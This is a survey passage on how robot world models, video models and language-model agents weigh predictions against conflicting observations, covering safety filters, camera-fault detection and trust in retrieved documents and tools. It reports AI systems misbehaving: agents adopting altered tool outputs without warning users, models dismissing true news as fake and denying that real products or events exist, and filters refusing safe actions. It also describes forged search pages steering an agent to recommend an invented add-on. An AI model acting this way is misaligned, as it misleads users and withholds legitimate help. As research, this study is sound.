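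A constant delay doesn't always produce such errors. If a robot drives towards a wall at a steady 1 m/s and its rangefinder is two-thirds of a second late, each reading is 67 cm too long. But the readings shrink at the rate the model predicts, so the prediction error is zero and the filter doesn't become more cautious. The prediction error appears only when the robot changes speed. An arm tipping out a tomato constantly changes its motion, so the delay is much easier to detect.

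### When caution can replace a diagnosis

The robot in front of the wall shows why the wrong diagnosis can do so little harm. The model predicts 10 m, the rangefinder returns 14 m, and a filter that gives the reading a weight of 0.8 moves its estimate to 13.2 m, so the prediction error is 3.2 m. If the radius around the estimate grows to 3.2 m, and we ignore the robot's own movement, the plausible distances run from 10 m to 16.4 m. The most dangerous of these is 10 m, the model's original prediction, so the robot drives as if the model had been right, even though the filter widened the range because the model might be wrong.

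If the rangefinder had returned 6 m, the estimate would be 6.8 m and the worst plausible distance would be 3.6 m, which is shorter than the distance given by either source. In both cases the robot is safe whether the error is in the model or the sensor.

This depends on the model giving the observation enough weight. An overconfident model that gives the 6 m reading a weight of one-sixth moves its estimate only to 9.3 m. The error is then 0.67 m and the worst plausible distance is 8.7 m, so the range excludes the wall the sensor has just detected. Cao and Bansal's encoder also combines the observation with the prediction, so it could understate an error in the same way.

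Caution also requires an action that is safe under every explanation of the mismatch, and standing still often isn't. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot arm holding a tilted block with a second block resting on it. If the surface is slippery enough, the upper block slides off even when the arm stays still. The safety policy therefore has to find a movement that helps, using a hidden state that the faulty sensor may have corrupted. That state was good enough when the images were two-thirds of a second old, but it might not be when a camera shows the wrong scene.

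When no safe action is available because even the safety policy's action produces too much disagreement, UNISafe halts the robot and asks for help. In the Jenga task, the robot carried on after Seo and colleagues changed the colour of the target block, but halted when the scene looked very different from its training. The rule depends on halting being safe, which is a reasonable assumption for an arm beside a Jenga tower but not for one that is partway through pouring something.

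### The cost in unfinished tasks

The block-pulling task in Seo and colleagues' paper shows how quickly caution can hurt performance. The last row is a version of UNISafe that doesn't distinguish uncertainty due to the networks' limited training from ordinary randomness.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
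| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, randomness included | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

In 100 runs, the version in the last row prevents two more failures than UNISafe and leaves 20 more tasks unfinished. It is worth using only if a failure is more than ten times as bad as an unfinished task. That may be true for a robot working near people, but it is very unlikely for one stacking blocks.

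A filter can prevent every failure but also stop the robot from doing anything useful. Seo and Bajcsy trained a filter against the worst outcome in a set of plausible ones, and excluded states unlike anything in the training data. With the exclusion, an arm sliding one block onto another succeeded in 66% of runs and failed in 25%. Without it, the arm had almost no failures and no successes, because the search for a worst case had found hidden states in which the block fell in physically impossible ways that no action could guard against.

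This concern also applies to Cao and Bansal's filter, because it too searches for a worst case and only the cap keeps it near realistic states. Seo and Bajcsy tried a set based on plain distance, calibrated in advance, with two simulated cars. For one car it marked 79% of safe states as unsafe, and for the other it missed 25% of the unsafe ones. Distance between hidden states is evidently a poor guide to whether the robot could get from one to the other. The harm is probably smaller for Cao and Bansal, since they search only one step ahead, whereas Seo and Bajcsy trained on whole futures of worst cases.

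How many safe actions a filter refuses also depends on what the hidden state leaves out. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compared filters in a maze with a randomly placed block. Each filter aimed to accept only 2% of dangerous actions. The block was visible in the images, but the world model's hidden state kept almost no information about it. A filter using that state couldn't tell a blocked path from a clear one, so it refused 30% of safe actions to stay within the 2% limit. The robot reached only 39% of the reachable goals, compared with 72% without a filter.

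A filter with its own image encoder, trained only to recognise danger, refused 16% of safe actions. With a slightly different version of this filter, the robot again reached 72% of the goals, and collisions with walls fell from 37% of runs to 6%. Mootz and colleagues tested only one maze and one world model, but the result suggests a weakness in Cao and Bansal's error score. If the hidden state doesn't contain the block, the predicted and inferred states will match wherever the block is. Cao and Bansal's world models learn to reconstruct images, so they are perhaps less likely to leave out an obstacle entirely.

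Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished after the mismatches, in some cases because the safety policy pulled the arm back from the vase to a position from which the task policy had never learned to continue. They argue that an unfinished task is a better error than a broken vase, because the robot can retry the task but can't undo the damage. Retrying helps if the cause of the mismatch has passed. If the camera is still two-thirds of a second late, the robot will meet the same mismatch again, and someone will have to find out whether the camera or the model is at fault before the robot can finish the job.

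## Large video models: Cosmos and V-JEPA 2

Cao and Bansal's filter measures Bayesian surprise by comparing its estimates of a hidden state before and after an observation. Some of the largest world models don't produce these two estimates. NVIDIA's Cosmos Predict-2.5 generates the next frames of a video. Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts a numerical description of the missing or future parts of a video, without attaching a probability to it. Using either model to check a camera therefore requires a substitute for Bayesian surprise, and each substitute researchers have tried loses part of what Bayesian surprise measures.

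### Three kinds of model in one game

In their work on game-playing agents, Zollicoffer and colleagues also tested their novelty detector on two models unlike DreamerV2. They used the Atari game Freeway and made the cars on its road invisible, changed their colours or froze them in place.

The first model, IRIS, is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. It turns each frame into a short series of tokens and predicts the next frame's tokens much as a language model predicts words. IRIS gives each possible token a probability, so one can compute a KL divergence, but it has no separate prior and posterior, so the researchers had to improvise both. They imitated an empty history by switching off the transformer's stored record of earlier steps, and a missing frame by feeding in zeros. They defined surprise, roughly, as how much the model's predictions changed when its own guess at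 the latest frame replaced the real one.

The second model, DIAMOND, is a diffusion model that produces the next image directly. It has no distribution over a hidden state, so Zollicoffer and colleagues could not compute the bound. Instead, they used their simpler detector, which compares images.

The table gives the average delay in steps, with the AUC in brackets. False positive rates were at most 1% for all three models.

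| Model and score | Invisible cars | Recoloured cars | Frozen cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2, KL bound | 0.01 or less (0.99 or more) | 0.01 or less (0.99 or more) | 0.01 or less (0.985) |
| IRIS, adapted KL bound | 8.35 (0.771) | 2.83 (0.876) | 13.4 (0.681) |
| DIAMOND, image difference | 0.01 or less (0.978) | 0.01 or less (0.977) | 0.01 or less (0.988) |

Zollicoffer and colleagues link the delays on IRIS to situations in Freeway that were rare in the model's training. The improvised terms may also contribute to the delays, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

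The result for DIAMOND looks almost as good as the original, but all three changes are easy to see on screen. Image comparison did much worse on DreamerV2 in Seaquest, a submarine game. When the researchers disabled the enemies, it took 112 steps to detect the change, compared with 0.2 for the KL bound. Image comparison also needs a hand-set threshold, which the KL bound avoids.

### A rejection score for Cosmos

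Cosmos also works by diffusion. It starts from random noise and, guided by the last few frames of the input video, removes the noise in stages until an image remains. If those frames are corrupted, the corruption spreads into the frames it generates. Zollicoffer and colleagues therefore adapted the single-camera version of WISER, which accepts clean frames, repairs lightly damaged ones and rejects the rest.

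The rejection score for a frame $x$ is

$$M(x) = \frac{1}{CHW}\sum_{c,h,w}\big(x_{c,h,w} - \hat{x}_{c,h,w}\big)^2, \qquad \hat{x} = f_\theta(x)$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the next frame that Cosmos generates from $x$ alone, and $C$, $H$ and $W$ are the numbers of colour channels, rows and columns. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so if $x$ is a normal frame, $f_\theta(x)$ should closely resemble it. Cosmos learned from ordinary video, so it presumably tends to follow a badly speckled frame with a cleaner one, which makes the difference between the two frames large.

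Movement also raises the score. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a robot arm's motion changes 4% of them by 0.5 between one frame and the next. Even with a perfect prediction, the score is 0.04 × 0.5², or 0.01. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every pixel of a still scene gives the same score if Cosmos removes all the noise. A threshold that rejects these noisy frames would also reject clean frames of a fast-moving arm.

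The opposite error is also possible. If Cosmos predicted another white frame after a completely white one, the score would be zero. This doesn't seem to have happened often in the test, since the method worked well on glare, but the formula doesn't prevent it.

Like the empty-history score that WISER uses with DreamerV3, this score ignores everything before $x$. A frozen image can therefore pass, but a prediction that has drifted can't cause the agent to reject a good frame.

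To repair a frame, the method compresses it, adds Gaussian noise to the compressed version, and runs the diffusion model to remove the noise. The noise hides fine corruption, and the model redraws the image from the broad shapes that remain. The method must add enough noise to hide the corruption, but too much also hides the scene, and the model then has to invent it.

### The pouring video

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested this on one video of a robot arm pouring liquid from a small pitcher into a glass. They corrupted 75% of the input with one of five kinds of noise, had Cosmos continue the video, and scored the result with PAI-Bench, a set of measures for generated video.

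| Corruption | Cosmos alone | With rejection and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Chromatic aberration | 0.774 | 0.808 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.767 | 0.810 |
| Glare | 0.726 | 0.809 |
| Jitter | 0.719 | 0.812 |
| Occlusion | 0.787 | 0.810 |
| Average | 0.755 | 0.810 |

The improvement is about 7% overall and largest for glare and jitter, which did the most damage. With the method, all five scores fall between 0.808 and 0.812, possibly because the filter removed nearly all the corruption and Cosmos was working from much the same clean frames each time. A score for uncorrupted input would help check this, but the table doesn't include one. A clean score of 0.81 would mean the method recovered all of the loss, while 0.90 would mean it recovered a bit over a third. A clean run would also show how often the filter rejects or needlessly redraws good frames.

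The quality score averages eight measures, most of which concern appearance, such as sharpness, smooth motion, a stable background, and whether the arm keeps its shape and colour. Two compare the generated video with the last clean frame of the input, but none compares it with what the arm did next. A video in which the liquid misses the glass could therefore score well, even though it would be useless to a robot deciding when to stop pouring. No agent acted on the generated frames, so the test shows only that filtering keeps corruption out of Cosmos's output in one scene. The evidence that filtering improves control comes from DreamerV3.

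### V-JEPA 2: an error without an expected size

V-JEPA 2 uses an encoder to turn patches of video into lists of numbers, called representations, and a predictor to estimate the representations of unseen patches. Predicting representations instead of generating images is meant to let the model ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact pattern of leaves on a tree. Surprise is the distance between the predicted representation and the one the encoder computes once the real frames arrive.

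This resembles the Kalman filter's $d^2$ without the division by expected variance. V-JEPA 2 makes a single prediction with no variance, and an error of the same size may be normal in a busy scene but strange in a simple one.

An earlier result suggested that the raw error might be good enough. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested the first V-JEPA on pairs of videos that were alike except that one contained something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The impossible video had the higher error in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, and in 66% and 62% on two other benchmarks. Guessing would give 50%. Untrained networks did much worse on IntPhys, so the model had learned something about how objects behave.

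A robot, however, gets a single video rather than a matched pair, so it needs a threshold for deciding when the model's prediction error is too high. Garrido and colleagues also chose the context length that gave the best accuracy for each model and physical property, so their figures are best-case results.

### A sphere that stops or falls

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested whether V-JEPA 2's prediction error follows physical impossibility or something else about the video. They simulated a sphere dropping towards a platform that was either solid or split by a gap. In each setting, the sphere either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is physically possible only on the solid platform, and falling further only through the gap.

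Hristov and colleagues used clips of a sphere that either stops or falls, on a solid platform or over a gap. Each motion is the same in both settings. If the model's prediction error measured impossibility, it would be higher for falling on the solid platform and for stopping over the gap. They built 256 configurations with different sphere sizes, positions, cameras and colours, and rendered each in its original colours and with two kinds of colour shift, for 3,072 clips in all. The largest version of V-JEPA 2 they tested received the first second of each four-second clip and predicted the rest.

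In both settings, the clips in which the sphere stops had a higher error on average than those in which it falls. Stopping is impossible over the gap, so the impossible clips there had a higher error than the possible ones, by 0.0069. On the solid platform, where falling is impossible, the impossible clips had a lower error, by 0.0067. The two clips in each setting share their first second, so the model makes the same prediction for both. On average, that prediction is closer to the clip in which the sphere falls, whether or not something is in the way. Perhaps continued motion is easier to predict than a sudden stop.

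Hristov and colleagues then set a threshold on 24 separate configurations and applied it unchanged to the 256. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of possible clips that pass and the share of impossible clips that the threshold flags, so guessing gives 50%. These are the results for clips in their original colours:

| Setting | Possible clips flagged | Impossible clips missed | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
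|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100% | 45.7% | 27.1% | 0.083 |
| Gap | 37.9% | 0.8% | 80.7% | 0.882 |
| Average of both | 68.9% | 23.2% | 53.9% | 0.499 |

The method seems to work fairly well when tested only on the gap. On the solid platform, however, the same threshold flags every clip of a sphere landing normally and misses nearly half of the clips in which the sphere passes through solid material. An AUROC of 0.083 means the impossible clip had the higher error only about 8% of the time.

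Reversing the rule, so that a low error counts as suspicious, would improve the results on the solid platform but ruin them over the gap. To choose between the rules, the agent would need to know whether something solid was under the sphere and what that implied, but the error was supposed to provide that judgement.

### Still images and shifted colours

The sphere test changes what happens in the world, but Hristov and colleagues also tested changes to the images alone, in ways that resemble camera faults. They used a smaller V-JEPA 2 model and 192 simulated videos, cut into 16-frame windows, of objects colliding, toppling like dominoes or interacting with water.

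First they replaced each window with a single frame repeated 16 times. In the average video, about 84% of windows had an error no higher than the average of their still versions. This is the opposite of what happened with the robot parked in an empty corridor, where a frozen feed matched the prediction better than a live one. An error threshold that catches a frozen camera may also reject a live view of a quiet room, because a working camera delivers still images when nothing moves. In a preliminary check of ten videos, six had a stretch with high error even though almost nothing moved. The test also doesn't show what would happen at the moment a camera freezes, because its windows were still from beginning to end, whereas a real camera freezes after showing movement.

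Then they shifted all the colours in a window by about 30° on the colour wheel, or darkened every pixel to 80% of its value. Both changes lowered the average error, whereas a fault detector needs the error to rise when the input is corrupted. The colour shift lowered the error by only 0.0031, about a ninth of the increase from repeating a frame. When they changed only the last four frames, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero. In these tests the encoder sees the whole window before the model predicts, so the score isn't based on a pure forecast. A version that saw only the past might behave differently.

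A colour shift can also hide a violation in the sphere clips, where the model did see only the past. When the colours shifted for the whole clip, the threshold missed 59% of impossible falls, up from 46% without the shift. When they shifted suddenly at the start of the part the model had to predict, it missed 66%, even though a sudden colour change is itself unexpected.

In other models, a colour change raises the error. Hristov and colleagues tested three world models that take an agent's actions into account, in a simulated task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block. Giving these models the wrong action raised their error, as a useful measure of surprise should. But a colour change that altered the pixels by a similar amount raised it more. The increase was about 16 times as large for DINO-WM and about six times as large for JEPA-WM. An engineer therefore can't know whether a tinted lens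 will raise or lower the error without testing the particular model.

The lowered error is the more dangerous result for an agent deciding whether to trust its camera. Suppose a film of dirt darkens every frame from a car's camera. If the film lowers the error, the car has less reason to doubt the dirty camera than it had to doubt the clean one. WISER's multi-sensor rule, which keeps the least surprising sensors, would select the dirty camera over an identical clean one if it used this error as its score. An agent can compare the frames from before and after a sudden fault, but if the fault lasts, the corrupted frames soon become the history from which the model predicts.

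### What the average hides

V-JEPA's error is normally averaged over all the patches in a frame or clip, though the part that matters may be tiny. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) marked where and when each impossible event became visible, then compared the error there with the error over everything the model predicted. The main model was a small V-JEPA trained on videos from head cameras worn by infants. At an early stage of training, the two measures gave different results on 43 of 150 pairs of videos. The impossible video could be identified only from the local error in 24 of those pairs, and only from the overall error in the other 19. Those 19 are more worrying because the model gave the right answer for reasons unconnected with the event.

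With a little more training, the disagreement grew to about 41% of pairs before shrinking. By the end, the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs, but they had agreed about as often before training began, and sometimes they agreed because both were wrong. Like Hristov and colleagues, Xu and Cai found an example in which the error at the site of the violation was lower for the impossible video, with three of their four models. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) describes surprise curves that look much the same for possible and impossible videos, which makes comparing their averages very sensitive to noise.

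Xu and Cai's model divides each frame into 196 patches. If a child stepping into the road covers two patches and doubles the error there, the average error for the frame rises by about 1%. The gap between possible and impossible sphere clips was about 1.4% of the threshold, which was already too small to persist when the setting changed. Taking the maximum instead of the average should help with brief events. Garrido and colleagues found that the highest error in a video worked better than the average when the model judged videos singly. But a maximum is more sensitive to one bad patch, so it would probably increase false alarms.

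### Restoring the expected error

A fixed threshold would be less of a problem if the model could estimate in advance how large its error was likely to be. Such estimates usually come from training an ensemble, as UNISafe does, but this takes too much compute for video models with billions of parameters. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead attaches a small extra network to a diffusion model that predicts video from a robot's actions. The extra network uses the video model's internal activity to estimate, for each small part of each frame, the probability that the prediction is accurate to within a chosen margin.

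They trained one version with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the prediction was accurate, 0 if it wasn't). The average penalty is lowest when the stated probability matches how often the prediction is accurate. If predictions for a patch are accurate 70% of the time, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30.

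The confidence estimates were well calibrated on recordings like the training data, but they correlated only weakly with the size of the error (−0.37 for the best version). Mei and colleagues also made 50 recordings of a real robot arm with unusual backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper attachments. In the examples they show, the network marked the regions where the generated video went wrong. However, the calibration guarantee covers only data like the training data, and a camera fault usually produces data unlike it.

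Mei and colleagues use these estimates to judge the generated video rather than the camera's frames. An agent could instead use them to judge the frames, distrusting a patch only where the model had been confident and the observation still disagreed. This would restore something like the Kalman filter's division by expected error. Whether it would have prevented the failure in the sphere test depends on whether the network would have been uncertain about stops, which nobody has tested.

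Ranking is another way to avoid a fixed threshold. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses V-JEPA 2 to try to pick the most physically plausible of several videos generated for the same request. Candidates for one scene share most of what makes that scene hard to predict, so those difficulties tend to cancel when the candidates are compared. Ranking can still fail, as it did in the sphere test, where the order was usually backwards on the solid platform.

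### A ruined frame is easier than a broken law

A video model that does badly on the falling-sphere clips could still detect a failing camera reliably. Every frame of those clips is sharp and well lit, and the possible and impossible versions differ only in where one object is, whereas glare changes every patch at once. The results from Freeway and the pouring video suggest that even crude image differences pick up severe changes. Hristov and colleagues say they do not estimate a general limit on anomaly detection. Their sphere clips come from one family of simulated scenes with few cameras and colours, and they didn't test V-JEPA 2 on glare or heavy noise.

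The trouble lies with faults between these extremes, such as darkening and colour shifts. These are ordinary camera problems that can be recognised without understanding physics, yet they lowered the error. The model does encode the information needed to detect them. Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on V-JEPA 2's representations to tell whether a video was unaltered, darkened, shifted in colour or partly recoloured, and it was right about 98% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These changes were stronger than the ones that lowered the error. Even plain statistics such as average colour and frame-to-frame change, with no world model, reached 79%. The same kind of classifier could tell possible from impossible events only 58% of the time.

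An engineer may therefore get better results from the model's representation than from its prediction error. *Foresight* (2026) uses features from V-JEPA 2-AC, a version trained to take a robot's actions into account, to detect failures in long robot-arm tasks. But a classifier needs examples of what it should detect, as the driving tests showed with a classifier trained only on Gaussian noise. A sensible system would use classifiers for the faults an engineer can list, such as dirt, darkness and a colour cast, and prediction error for the rest. Its threshold for prediction error would be checked on ordinary footage of things stopping, falling and standing still.

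## Language models: weighing a document against prior belief

Unlike V-JEPA 2, which attaches no probability to its predictions, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so it seems better equipped to compare what it predicted with what it received. This comparison arises whenever the model searches the web or runs a program before answering. The retrieved document or tool result is the observation, and the answer the model would have given without it is the prediction. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes a score, similar to Bayesian surprise, for how far a competing text shifts the meaning of a model's output.

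Language models resemble world models only in part. A world model predicts a fraction of a second ahead from what the agent has just observed, while a language model's belief about who governs a country comes from training data that may be more than a year old, and the world has often changed since then. A language model also assigns its probabilities to words, so a true report in odd wording can be less probable than a false one that reads fluently.

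The biggest difference between a document and a camera image is that a document is somebody's assertion. An author may be mistaken, as a camera may fail, but an author may also lie. The model therefore has to estimate how likely the source would be to make the claim if the claim were false. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) tests whether models allow for this by presenting the same information once as something "you learned" and once as something "someone said".

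### ClashEval: documents altered by degrees

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a passage that contained the answer. They then altered the passages to varying degrees, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and changing names slightly, significantly or comically. For example, they changed Miami to Fort Lauderdale, the invented Marisole, or Miameme.

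Six models answered each question with and without a passage. When a model's own answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the passage was right, both models used it about 90% of the time, so Claude Opus resisted false passages better without losing the benefit of true ones.

Larger alterations were less persuasive. For one drug, the correct maximum dose was 30 mg and GPT-4o's own answer was 20. It accepted passages that gave 30 or 45 mg, but kept its 20 when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300. It behaved much like a gate around its own belief, which lets through the plausible errors that a doctor would also be least likely to catch. (The reference answers aren't perfect either. One of the paper's examples puts the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating at 49.45 seconds, an average of about 730 km/h.)

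Models also switched to the passage's answer less often when they gave their first answer more probability. Ten extra percentage points of probability reduced switching by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the case.

### Token probability as a trust signal

Wu and colleagues used this pattern to build a correction. A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each has a probability. Write $\bar p_0$ for the average token probability of the answer without the passage, and $\bar p_c$ for that of the answer with it. The simple correction keeps the model's own answer if

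$$\bar p_0 > \bar p_c$$

and otherwise uses the answer based on the passage. The two averages aren't directly comparable, though, because answers given with a passage tend to have higher probabilities, presumably since the model is copying. The calibrated version therefore compares percentiles. Suppose the model's own answer has a probability of 0.80, higher than 65% of its answers without passages, and the passage-based answer has 0.97, higher than only 40% of its answers with them. The simple rule picks the passage and the calibrated rule picks the model's own answer.

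The table shows results for GPT-4o. The paper reports each kind of error as a share of all cases. Half of the cases had a false passage, so the table doubles those shares to give the error rate within each half.

| Method | Accuracy | Adopted a false passage | Kept a wrong answer despite a true passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.5% | 61% | 4% |
| Token probability | 69.3% | 39% | 9% |
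| Calibrated token probability | 75.4% | 21% | 17% |

The calibrated rule removes about two-thirds of the first error and quadruples the second. For Llama 3, a smaller model, false rejections rose from 4% to 38%. Whether the rule helps overall depends on how often documents are wrong, and Wu and colleagues point out that their data contains far more errors than real searches would. At GPT-4o's error rates, the rule does more harm than good if the document is wrong in fewer than about a quarter of conflicts.

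Token probability also contains no information about the source. A model can assign as high a probability to tokens it copies from a forged page as to tokens it copies from a genuine one. Similarly, if a filter readily adjusts its estimate to match a faulty rangefinder, its predictions will then agree with the faulty readings, and surprise will be low.

### How often would this source be wrong?

Suppose a model gives a claim a 1% chance of being true. A source asserts it, and would do so with probability 0.95 if the claim were true and 0.005 if it were false. By Bayes' rule the claim now has a probability of

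$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.005} = 0.66$$

Although the claim was very unlikely at first, the model should now assign it a probability above 50%. A rule that rejected every claim with a prior below 5% would discard it, just as ECMWF's gate discarded correct readings from storm Martin.

The 0.005 is the chance that the source would make this particular false claim, which can be much lower than its overall error rate. If a reference book is wrong 5% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over ten possible wrong values, it prints each wrong value 0.5% of the time. A forger's errors aren't spread out this way, because a forger is promoting a particular claim. If the source would assert this claim 5% of the time when it was false, the probability that the claim is true drops from 66% to 16%.

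A second, equally reliable source raises the probability from 66% to 99.7% if its errors are independent of the first source's. If it copied the first source, the probability stays at 66%.

Researchers can test whether a model updates its beliefs according to Bayes' rule. *BASIL* (2025) asks a model for its prior, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and its updated belief. It then compares the updated belief with the one Bayes' rule gives. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models updated more consistently with the rule. But it measures consistency by correlation, so a model that always moved half as far as it should could still score well.

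### Agents that believe their tools

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models that could choose their own searches. They rewrote the search results to support a false answer and counted how often that answer appeared in the agent's final response. For one question, the agent had to say who the German chancellor was.

| False answer | Example | Average adoption |
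|---|---|---|
| Once true, or easily confused with the truth | Olaf Scholz | 68.0% |
| Invented name or wildly implausible number | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% |
| Answer to an unrelated question | 11 | 12.6% |

The models accepted an invented chancellor as the answer about three times as often as they accepted the number 11. One likely reason is that someone unknown to the models could have taken office since their training, whereas a number can't be a chancellor. But the models also abandoned correct answers about facts that can't change. All 14 could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to a monkey called Albert II after a search. On questions that the models had answered correctly without searching, they adopted the plausible false answer 56.4% of the time.

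Stronger models did somewhat better. On 90 of the questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted 49% to 59% of the plausible false answers and abandoned their own correct answers 33% to 40% of the time.

How a result reached a model could matter more than the result's content. In another test, Yang and colleagues altered the numbers that a program returned for arithmetic problems. Six models adopted 40.2% of the false results when they ran the program themselves, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output in the prompt. The models could evidently do the arithmetic, but they behaved as if a program they had run almost never errs. That assumption is usually fair, but it was wrong here.

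Many of the models also showed signs of doubt. When one Qwen model adopted a false arithmetic result, its written reasoning included a mention of a conflict 96% of the time and the correct value 64% of the time. Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of final answers that contained a false result included a warning to the user. In three models, a simple classifier trained on internal activity could tell true arithmetic results from altered ones almost perfectly, so the models encoded the difference but didn't act on it. V-JEPA 2 had a similar gap between what its representations encoded and what its prediction error revealed.

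By Bayes' rule, a model should rely much less on a source that is usually wrong. Yang and colleagues labelled search results with a reliability of 0.10 or 0.95 and told six models to take the labels into account. On average, the models adopted a result 71.5% of the time when its score was low and 73.7% when it was high, a difference that could be chance. The words "Low" and "High" worked slightly better, at 70.3% and 74.9%. Telling the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption in searches from 75.4% to 70.0% without lowering accuracy on true results, but further training helped little.

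*When to Trust Tools?* (2026) describes an audit of more than 32,000 cases of mathematical reasoning with tools. When the model's reasoning and the tool disagreed, the model followed its own reasoning more than half the time. These conflicts arose naturally and could result from the model's own mistakes, whereas Yang and colleagues created theirs by altering the tool's output. The two studies suggest that models lack a dependable way to decide which side is wrong, and that making them trust tools more, or less, would not fix both errors, wrongly trusting the tool and wrongly rejecting it.

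Agents find it even harder to weigh evidence that contradicts itself. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, gave agents two passages with incompatible answers. An agent running GPT-5 answered 3.2% of these questions correctly, compared with 58.4% when both passages gave the correct answer. Some agents noticed such conflicts early in a task but gave wrong final answers without mentioning the remaining doubt.

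### True reports that models rejected

A model can also dismiss a true report. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, describes how Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release in November 2025. The model, whose training data ended in 2024, insisted that it was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways". He then found that he had left its search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model accepted the date.

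Suspicion of pasted articles is reasonable, since a user can forge them more easily than live search results. The model's mistake was giving a date in 2025 too low a prior probability. People use a model only after its training data ends, often for a year or more, so that date should have seemed likely before Karpathy offered any proof.

Search didn't fully fix the problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user's account from February 2026, quotes reasoning in which Gemini 3 Pro treated genuine search results as satire, simulation or an "alternate reality", though its final answers were nearly always reasonable. The agents with altered tools expressed doubts about false results and then used them, and Gemini did the same with true ones, so written doubt is a poor guide to what a model will do. An earlier version, Gemini 2.5, attributed dates from 2025 to a fault in the user's system clock,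 according to *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum.

These refusals can mislead people about serious events. When the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, WIRED asked several chatbots why. The free version of ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* notes that Perplexity also got the news wrong, while Claude and Google did not.

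### Suspicion that doesn't discriminate

One way to guard against false documents is to ask the model whether each one is fake. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested this with four models, using news passages retrieved for forecasting questions. The models labelled 97.9% of the fabricated articles as fabricated, but also 45.7% of the genuine passages. They could not check events after their training data ended, so they had trouble telling real news from invented news.

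The models are therefore only about twice as likely to apply the label "fabricated" to a fake article as to a genuine one. If one article in twenty were fake, an article with that label would still have a 90% chance of being genuine. A filter based on the label would discard nearly half of all real news. When the same models made forecasts instead of judging articles, they followed the fabricated articles.

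Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, found that one model rejected true search results and another believed false ones. They asked both models for add-ons to OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. With genuine search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 denied that OpenClaw or any way to extend it existed in 8 of 10 cases, while GPT-5.4-mini never did. When the results included three false pages recommending an invented add-on, GPT-5.4-mini told the user to install it in all 10 cases. Claude refused every time, so it would have had a perfect score on a test with only false pages.

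False pages were more persuasive when they appeared to come from different sources. One, two and three apparently separate sources persuaded Gemini 3 Flash in 39%, 55% and 77% of cases, while repeating the same source made little difference. The model discounted obvious copies, as it should, but treated pages as independent when the same hidden author had written them all. ECMWF's system made a comparable mistake when it treated hourly reports from one faulty Antarctic station as if they came from many stations.

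Claude's denials also depended on what the user wanted to do. In four of the scenarios, Chen and colleagues replaced a risky action with a harmless one, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking a flight. Claude then stopped denying that the product existed, although it still withheld a useful answer in 75% of cases. Higher stakes justify demanding more evidence before acting. A 66% chance that an add-on is genuine is high enough to mention it but far too low to let it run a payroll. But the stakes don't affect whether the product exists, so a model that doubts an add-on should decline to install it but shouldn't tell the user that it isn't real.
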